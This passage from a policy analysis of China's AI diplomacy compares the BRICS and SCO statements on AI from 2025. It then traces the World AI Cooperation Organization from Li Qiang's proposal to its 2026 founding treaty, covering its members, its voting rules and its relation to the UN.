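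The commercial half of the argument is that switching suppliers is costly. A government that buys cloud computing from one supplier, trains its staff on it and builds public services on top would have to move data, rewrite software and retrain people to change supplier later. American firms benefit from this too. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), another Fudan report, recounts how the Biden administration required G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to give up Huawei equipment as part of a deal with Microsoft. A Microsoft executive suggested that the Emirates would then find it increasingly hard to go back.

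I find this worry much more persuasive for chips and cloud services than for the workshops or the open models. A government can run a downloaded model on its own machines, alter it, and replace it when a better one appears. A six-day workshop in Shanghai won't tie anyone to Huawei, though the company visits also serve as a sales pitch. Fu said that the workshops let participants see "firsthand the dynamic momentum of AI development".

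Recipient countries reply that they want access and a choice of suppliers. In Zhang (2026), *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*, Milambo warns that gaps in computing power, data and finance could widen inequality between countries, and asks for help that fits each country's own priorities. "Capacity building is not a transfer, it is a partnership," he told the Group of Friends. MERICS agrees with much of this. It acknowledges that Huawei's equipment is affordable and meets local needs, notes that the White House's July 2025 AI plan does not address the Global South's role in AI, and urges democracies to make a better offer.

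Yao shares some of the critics' concern. The Fudan report warns against cooperation that stops at equipment purchases, access to platforms or short-term training, and it opposes clauses that would make partners cut ties with other technology suppliers. Both are sensible standards. The workshops clearly fail the first, because they offer only short-term training. Judging whether Chinese contracts meet the second would require reading them.

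### The BRICS and SCO statements side by side

The political half of the criticism, that China is building support for its own norms, is easier to check because two groups that include China published their views on AI in 2025. BRICS leaders issued their text in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July, under Brazil's chairmanship. SCO leaders issued a much shorter text in Tianjin on 1 September, with China as host. The table compares the BRICS text with the SCO's official Russian text.

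| | BRICS leaders, Rio | SCO leaders, Tianjin |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | At the core of AI governance, with regional and multi-stakeholder bodies as complements | Central role in decisions on AI, taking account of national priorities and rules |
| Sovereignty | Every country's right to its own regulation and technological autonomy, "while upholding fundamental rights" | Respect for state sovereignty as the basis for dialogue on AI |
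| Open source | Encouraged, in line with national policies, partly so that outsiders can inspect AI systems | No mention |
| Capacity-building | Access to technology and critical components, fewer financial barriers, training; no Chinese programme named | Welcome for China's 2024 plan and the Group of Friends; linked infrastructure, university exchanges, investment |
| Safety | Human oversight, audits for bias, prevention of misuse, attention to long-term risks, prudence about AGI | Safe and responsible development, trustworthy systems, a balance between development and security |

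Both groups are close to China on the UN and sovereignty. The BRICS leaders' call for access to "critical components" also fits China's campaign against chip controls, although they named no country and did not use the word "overstretching". The leaders wanted to avoid fragmented and duplicate governance efforts "at all costs", but China proposed a new AI organisation less than three weeks later.

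Much of the rest of the BRICS statement looks more Brazilian than Chinese. The leaders asked for fair payment when AI developers use copyrighted work, protection for workers, privacy safeguards, and respect for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. According to Jiang, Brazil is active on that recommendation and brings its experience of data-protection law to UN discussions. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the summit that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria's report for the Brazilian chairmanship, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. Li Qiang gave a similar warning later that month about an "exclusive game". BRICS does not appear to have published the drafts, so the attribution to Brazil is an inference from its known positions.

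Open source is harder to attribute to one country. Brazil's public news agency put it in the headline of Cardoso (2025), *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, but Wang had already offered in 2024 to build open-source communities. Chinese state television illustrated Sun (2025), *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, with the logo of a Chinese-run centre that the BRICS leaders had not mentioned.

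The BRICS leaders also went further on safety by asking for a prudent approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They specifically feared that a few actors would control AGI and make other countries dependent on them. They did not discuss AGI escaping human control, although they insisted elsewhere on "ultimate authority and oversight from humans". They excluded military uses altogether.

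China's influence is clearer at the SCO summit in Tianjin. SCO leaders welcomed China's capacity-building plan and the Group of Friends, and they supported linking AI infrastructure, the first of Wang's five areas. *Shanghai Cooperation Organisation Summit in China Consolidates the Anti-West Bloc*, published by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, attributes the summit's proposals for closer AI cooperation to China. But the leaders also welcomed other members' projects, such as the Russian conference AI Journey and a General Assembly resolution of 25 July 2025 on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia.

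Central Asian projects also appear in the summit's main document, the Tianjin Declaration. In the official Chinese text, the leaders take note of a plan for a regional AI centre in Dushanbe, Tajikistan's capital, and of a suggestion to use Alem.AI, an international AI centre in Kazakhstan. They also take note of a proposed SCO mechanism for AI cooperation. In diplomatic language, "taking note" is weaker than welcoming or supporting.

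### India's absence from the SCO statement

The SCO has ten members, but an unofficial English translation, Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, lists only nine countries at the top of the AI statement, omitting India. The official Russian text lists the same nine, so the omission is not a translation error.

India still supported SCO cooperation on AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi signed the Tianjin Declaration, in which all ten members affirmed every country's equal right to develop and use AI and promised to guard jointly against its risks. Yao places the equal-rights line in the AI statement, but it appears only in the declaration, which India supported. The Tribune's *At Tianjing Summit, India other SCO member countries commit to collaborate* (2025) reported that India had joined the others on AI.

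There seems to be no official explanation for the omission. The Wire (2025) does not discuss the AI statement, but reports that India again withheld its support from the Belt and Road Initiative and the SCO's economic strategy to 2030. India may have objected to the passages on linked infrastructure and investment, which resemble the economic plans it avoids, or to praising Chinese programmes by name, but both explanations are guesses.

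### Centres, roadmaps and follow-up

The China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center, whose logo Chinese television used, opened in Beijing in July 2024, a year before the Rio summit. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology runs it under China's industry ministry, so it is better understood as a Chinese institution for working with BRICS countries than as a BRICS body. At the launch, a Chinese vice-minister suggested that it work on joint research, industrial cooperation, standards and a "BRICS plan" for AI governance. In its first reported step, that August, it invited companies and universities to submit examples of cooperation.

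Jiang finds that BRICS still lacks effective institutional arrangements for AI on technical standards, data governance and cybersecurity, and that its members want different things. India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates rely heavily on Western technology and try to limit the risks of doing so. Sanctions have pushed Russia and Iran towards self-sufficiency. Brazil, South Africa and Egypt are looking for alternatives to reduce their dependence. These governments can agree that access should be fair, but they would struggle to agree on a common cloud or chip supplier.

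The SCO has a more formal plan. In Chengdu on 12 June 2025, its members agreed on a roadmap for carrying out an existing programme of AI cooperation. In the Tianjin Declaration, all ten leaders, including Modi, called for its implementation but did not describe its contents. The SCO's deputy secretary-general, Oleg Kopylov, said the organisation would promote links between members' AI and digital infrastructure, according to China Daily (2025). A separate SCO statement on science and technology adds joint laboratories and demonstration projects in farming, energy, education and health care, all on a voluntary basis.

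Neither AI statement contains an enforcement mechanism, and neither group set a deadline, committed a specific sum of money or assigned anyone to check compliance. BRICS leaders called their statement a set of guidelines to apply through national or international frameworks, and said they were open to revising it. In the Russian text of the SCO statement, member states "intend" to act, which is weaker than the "will" in the English translation. At the Tianjin summit, China offered the SCO a centre for AI applications, and Yao records that a China-SCO forum on AI released a plan for one. In July 2026, Xi still listed such centres for the SCO and BRICS among the things China would develop over the next five years.

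## The World AI Cooperation Organization, from proposal to treaty

WAICO advanced further than any other proposal China made in 2025. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day the Action Plan appeared, and less than a year later 29 governments signed a treaty to found the organisation. By November 2026 China had ratified the treaty and counted 38 founding members, but WAICO was not yet running.

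### The proposal in 2025

Li presented the organisation as a way for governments to work together on AI. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) linked it to a wider Chinese effort to make AI development and governance more open and equitable. The government intended WAICO to promote practical cooperation on innovation, help developing countries close the AI divide, and align national AI strategies, rules and standards more closely. China was tentatively considering Shanghai for the headquarters.

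Ma Zhaoxu made the most specific promise, saying that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The details of the charter had not yet been made public, and Ma added little when he promoted the organisation at the UN in September.

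Xi took up the proposal on 1 November, at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. His speech, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), included one sentence on it, in which he hoped that WAICO would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards". He then offered to help APEC members improve AI literacy and narrow the AI divide in the region.

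Reuters reported this as a push for a global body to govern AI, which suggests something stronger than Xi described. A regulator can make binding rules, check compliance and penalise violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency has part of this power, because states that accept its safeguards must let inspectors check their nuclear material. A coordinating body helps governments compare and align their policies, but each government decides what to adopt. Xi spoke of cooperation on rules and did not mention inspectors, licences or penalties.

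A voluntary standard can become compulsory when a government writes it into law or buys only products that meet it. A body with no power over companies could therefore still shape what they have to do if enough of its members used its standards.

APEC did not take up the proposal. Its leaders instead adopted the APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030), a voluntary programme to encourage AI innovation, build skills so that more people can benefit, and attract investment in AI infrastructure. The initiative overlaps with much of the capacity-building China wanted but leaves the work to APEC's existing structures. APEC decides by consensus, so both China and the United States had to accept the text, and the United States had rejected global governance of AI weeks earlier. By the end of 2025, China had not explained what voting rules WAICO would use, who would fund it or what it could require of its members.

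### The agreement of July 2026

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes "international cooperation and global governance" on AI (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). It is permanently based in Shanghai. The next day, Xi attended the city's World AI Conference in person for the first time (Vaid, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, 2026).

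Xi called the founding an important milestone in the history of AI development, and Xinhua made a larger claim in its headline, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which works under the OECD's AI principles, already existed. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes WAICO as that partnership's counterpart for developing countries. It also pairs WAICO with the World Data Organization in Beijing, another new Chinese-backed body.

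WAICO has two main organs. A Council of member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, and can create working groups and subsidiary bodies.

Each member has one vote in the Council, according to Anna Sytnik's article in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (2026) on the agreement text published in Russia. Members first seek consensus and, if that fails, decide by a two-thirds majority. If that means two-thirds of all members, a decision would need 26 of 38 votes. On paper, the other members could therefore outvote China, the host, which would need 12 allies to block a decision. The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian uses of AI, as resolution 79/325 does for the two UN bodies.

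WAICO's published functions are those of a coordinating body. The RCC, a regional group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists the main ones in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another, and supporting open-source software. Three days after the signing, Xinhua described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that would not put "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That wording could allow constraints that members think necessary, but neither account mentions a power to inspect, license or punish.

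Xinhua also gave three priorities for the organisation's work. The first is capacity-building through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. The second is matching countries that need AI products or expertise with those that can supply them, under the "AI Plus" label that China already uses at home and abroad. The third is supporting the UN and helping carry out the Global Digital Compact. The list does not include the technical and ethical guidelines that Ma had wanted to start with. Harmonising standards is still among WAICO's functions, so China may have postponed that work rather than dropped it. Starting with training courses instead of rules does make the organisation much easier for governments to join.

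It is still unclear how the organization will be funded. Xinhua's summary of the agreement lists purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, among other things, but does not mention a budget or contributions. If China pays for most of the Secretariat and provides most of the training, other members will hesitate to use their two-thirds majority against it.

Signing a treaty of this kind usually shows that a government intends to join, and ratification, often by a parliament, makes the commitment binding. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published in full. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of the session reports, without giving a reason, that lawmakers also removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology. He had represented China at the Global Dialogue in Geneva four months earlier.

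Three days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said China was the first country to ratify, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Guo said China would keep working to turn WAICO into a functioning organisation focused on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The organisation had still been settling its leadership in the summer, and its visible activity in its first four months was mostly gaining signatures.

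### Who joined and who stayed out

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through their ambassadors in Beijing, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names the eight as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. SESEC lists all 37 states. The names the Foreign Ministry published match that list, as do those in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which relays Reuters.

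The table sets that list against the full membership of the three smaller forums in which China promoted its AI policies in 2025.

| Forum | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July | Total | Not among the 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa | Iran | 7 of 11 | Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| SCO | Belarus, China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Iran | 9 of 10 | India |
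| APEC | China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia | Brunei, Vietnam | 6 of 21 | The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and 11 others |

On 19 August, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a thirty-eighth state had joined. The new member could raise the BRICS or APEC figure by one.

The most striking result is in the SCO, where the nine members that signed are the same nine that signed the organisation's AI statement in Tianjin. Among the BRICS members that did not sign, India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates all rely heavily on Western technology, a pattern Jiang had described before the signing. Egypt's absence is more surprising, since one of its diplomats had been among those who praised the Chinese workshops most warmly. In APEC, which China chaired in 2026, fewer than a third of the members signed, and none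 of the signatories was a rich American ally.

More than half of the signatories, 21 of the 37, are not full members of any of the three forums, and 11 of those 21 are African. The 21 include Kenya, Senegal, Serbia, Cuba, Laos and Zambia, which leads the Group of Friends at the UN together with China. China evidently won their signatures through the UN or through direct ties between governments, and the BRICS and SCO statements can have had little effect on their decisions to sign.

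Dozens of developing countries have now given China more explicit support than Basu could find in May 2026, but the treaty they signed requires very little of them. Xinhua stressed that members remain free to cooperate with anyone else, a useful assurance when Washington was, as Stanciuc reported, pressing countries to choose a side. As far as China is concerned, Indonesia or Kenya can join WAICO and keep buying American chips.

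According to SESEC, a Chinese science-exchange centre estimates that the 37 signatory states hold nearly half of the world's territory and population. But their populations add up to about 40% of the world's total, and more than a third of those people live in China. No member of the European Union or the G7 signed.

### India's absence

India had signalled its position before anyone drafted the treaty. Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body* reported before the Tianjin summit that New Delhi would probably welcome SCO language on AI cooperation but avoid formal membership of WAICO. The article attributed this to India's desire to preserve its "strategic autonomy", or freedom to work with rival powers without joining either camp, and its plan to promote inclusive governance at its own AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

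The forecast was right about membership but too optimistic about Tianjin, where India stayed out of the AI statement. Strategic autonomy alone doesn't explain India's absence from WAICO very well, because members remain free to work with others, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which also value their independence, all signed. India's own ambitions probably explain more. It hosts summits in order to speak for developing countries on AI, and would gain little from taking one seat among 38 in an organisation that China conceived and houses in Shanghai.

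India, which had declined to join the Chinese-led body, was due to host the BRICS summit in September 2026. The Week (2026) pointed out in July that this put India in a "peculiar position", since the other four founding members of BRICS had all joined. India would be chairing a discussion of AI among governments that were mostly members of the organisation.

### Complement or rival to the UN

China spent two years urging other governments to make AI rules at the UN, then founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a separate body. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, described WAICO as a push to shape global technology governance "outside the United Nations system".

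One practical concern is that many developing countries have only a few officials who work on AI diplomacy, and those who spend a week in Shanghai are not available in Geneva or New York. Another is that if WAICO writes standards while the Global Dialogue produces summaries, the work that most affects companies will take place where most UN members have no vote. WAICO has 38 members, about a fifth of the General Assembly, whereas most UN members had sent delegations to the Dialogue ten days before the Shanghai signing.

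China argues, as Ma did in 2025, that WAICO and the UN reinforce each other. The founding agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, any state may join, and WAICO intends to explore cooperation with the UN. This openness does separate WAICO from the "exclusive groups" that China criticises, because poor countries can join it but not the G7.

Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, which helped China more than an argument would have. At the conference the next day, he called WAICO a "natural development". According to Xinhua, his full remark was that it developed naturally from the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. The remark was about WAICO's Chinese origins, and left open whether it fits the UN's plans and how it should divide work with the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Guterres added that "every nation needs a seat at the table", a principle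 that the UN satisfies better than a body with 38 members. Still, his presence at the signing was a considerable courtesy, and suggests that the UN leadership did not regard WAICO as a threat.

China's argument is stronger on capacity-building. If WAICO trained officials or found partners for a hospital's AI project, it would be doing work that the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue have neither the mandate nor the money to do. WAICO could conflict with the UN over standards. In the Action Plan, China favoured leaving these to established bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. WAICO could harmonise standards by helping its members adopt those that the established bodies have already agreed, which would strengthen the UN's role. If its working groups start to write their own standards, the objection will be correct.

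### Chinese influence and the place of safety

Researchers disagree more about what the other members will get out of WAICO than about China's intentions. In *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, an assessment for Chatham House, Kynge (2026) argues that China wants to set the rules for the use of AI as its models catch up with American ones. SESEC sees WAICO as the product of years of work on an alternative governance architecture and compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative. It considers WAICO's scale large enough to deserve global attention, but leaves open whether members will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese-led standards.

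The second outcome would not require China to win any votes. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capacity. When a working group needs a draft standard for testing medical AI, for example, the members with engineers available will write it, and those engineers will mostly be Chinese. Chinese products would then already comply, while competitors would have to pay to adapt theirs. Western companies have had the same advantage in older standards bodies for decades, but one member's lead over the rest is unusually large here.

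Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, raises much the same doubt from inside a founding member state. Sytnik observes that most countries take part in discussing AI rules, while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. WAICO might turn the Global South's numerical majority into technological influence, or it might widen China's sphere of influence. Equal votes make the Council formally egalitarian, but they do not provide members with data centres.

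Favourable judgements come mostly from participants. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI. RCC, six of whose members signed the agreement, called it an important step towards balanced rules that take account of countries still building their digital capacity. Both have an interest in WAICO's success, but they also have a reasonable point, because the existing clubs have given these countries few chances to vote.

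Safety is one of WAICO's stated aims but hardly features in its programme. In its account of the agreement, the Foreign Ministry refers to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC adds mitigating risks and promoting secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. But none of the three main functions that RCC lists is specifically about safety, nor is any of the three priorities that Xinhua reported. Xi's promise at the conference to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" concerned China's own laws, standards and ethical guidelines.

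WAICO differs considerably from what others were asking for. At the 2025 conference where Li proposed it, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported an international consortium to deal with emerging risks. Two weeks before the treaty signing, the Scientific Panel warned about the control of highly autonomous systems. The agreement permits WAICO's Council to respond by setting up a working group to share test results or agree on common evaluations. Neither the American government nor any American company would be obliged to take part, but the group could still be useful for examining Chinese models, which many of the members already use.
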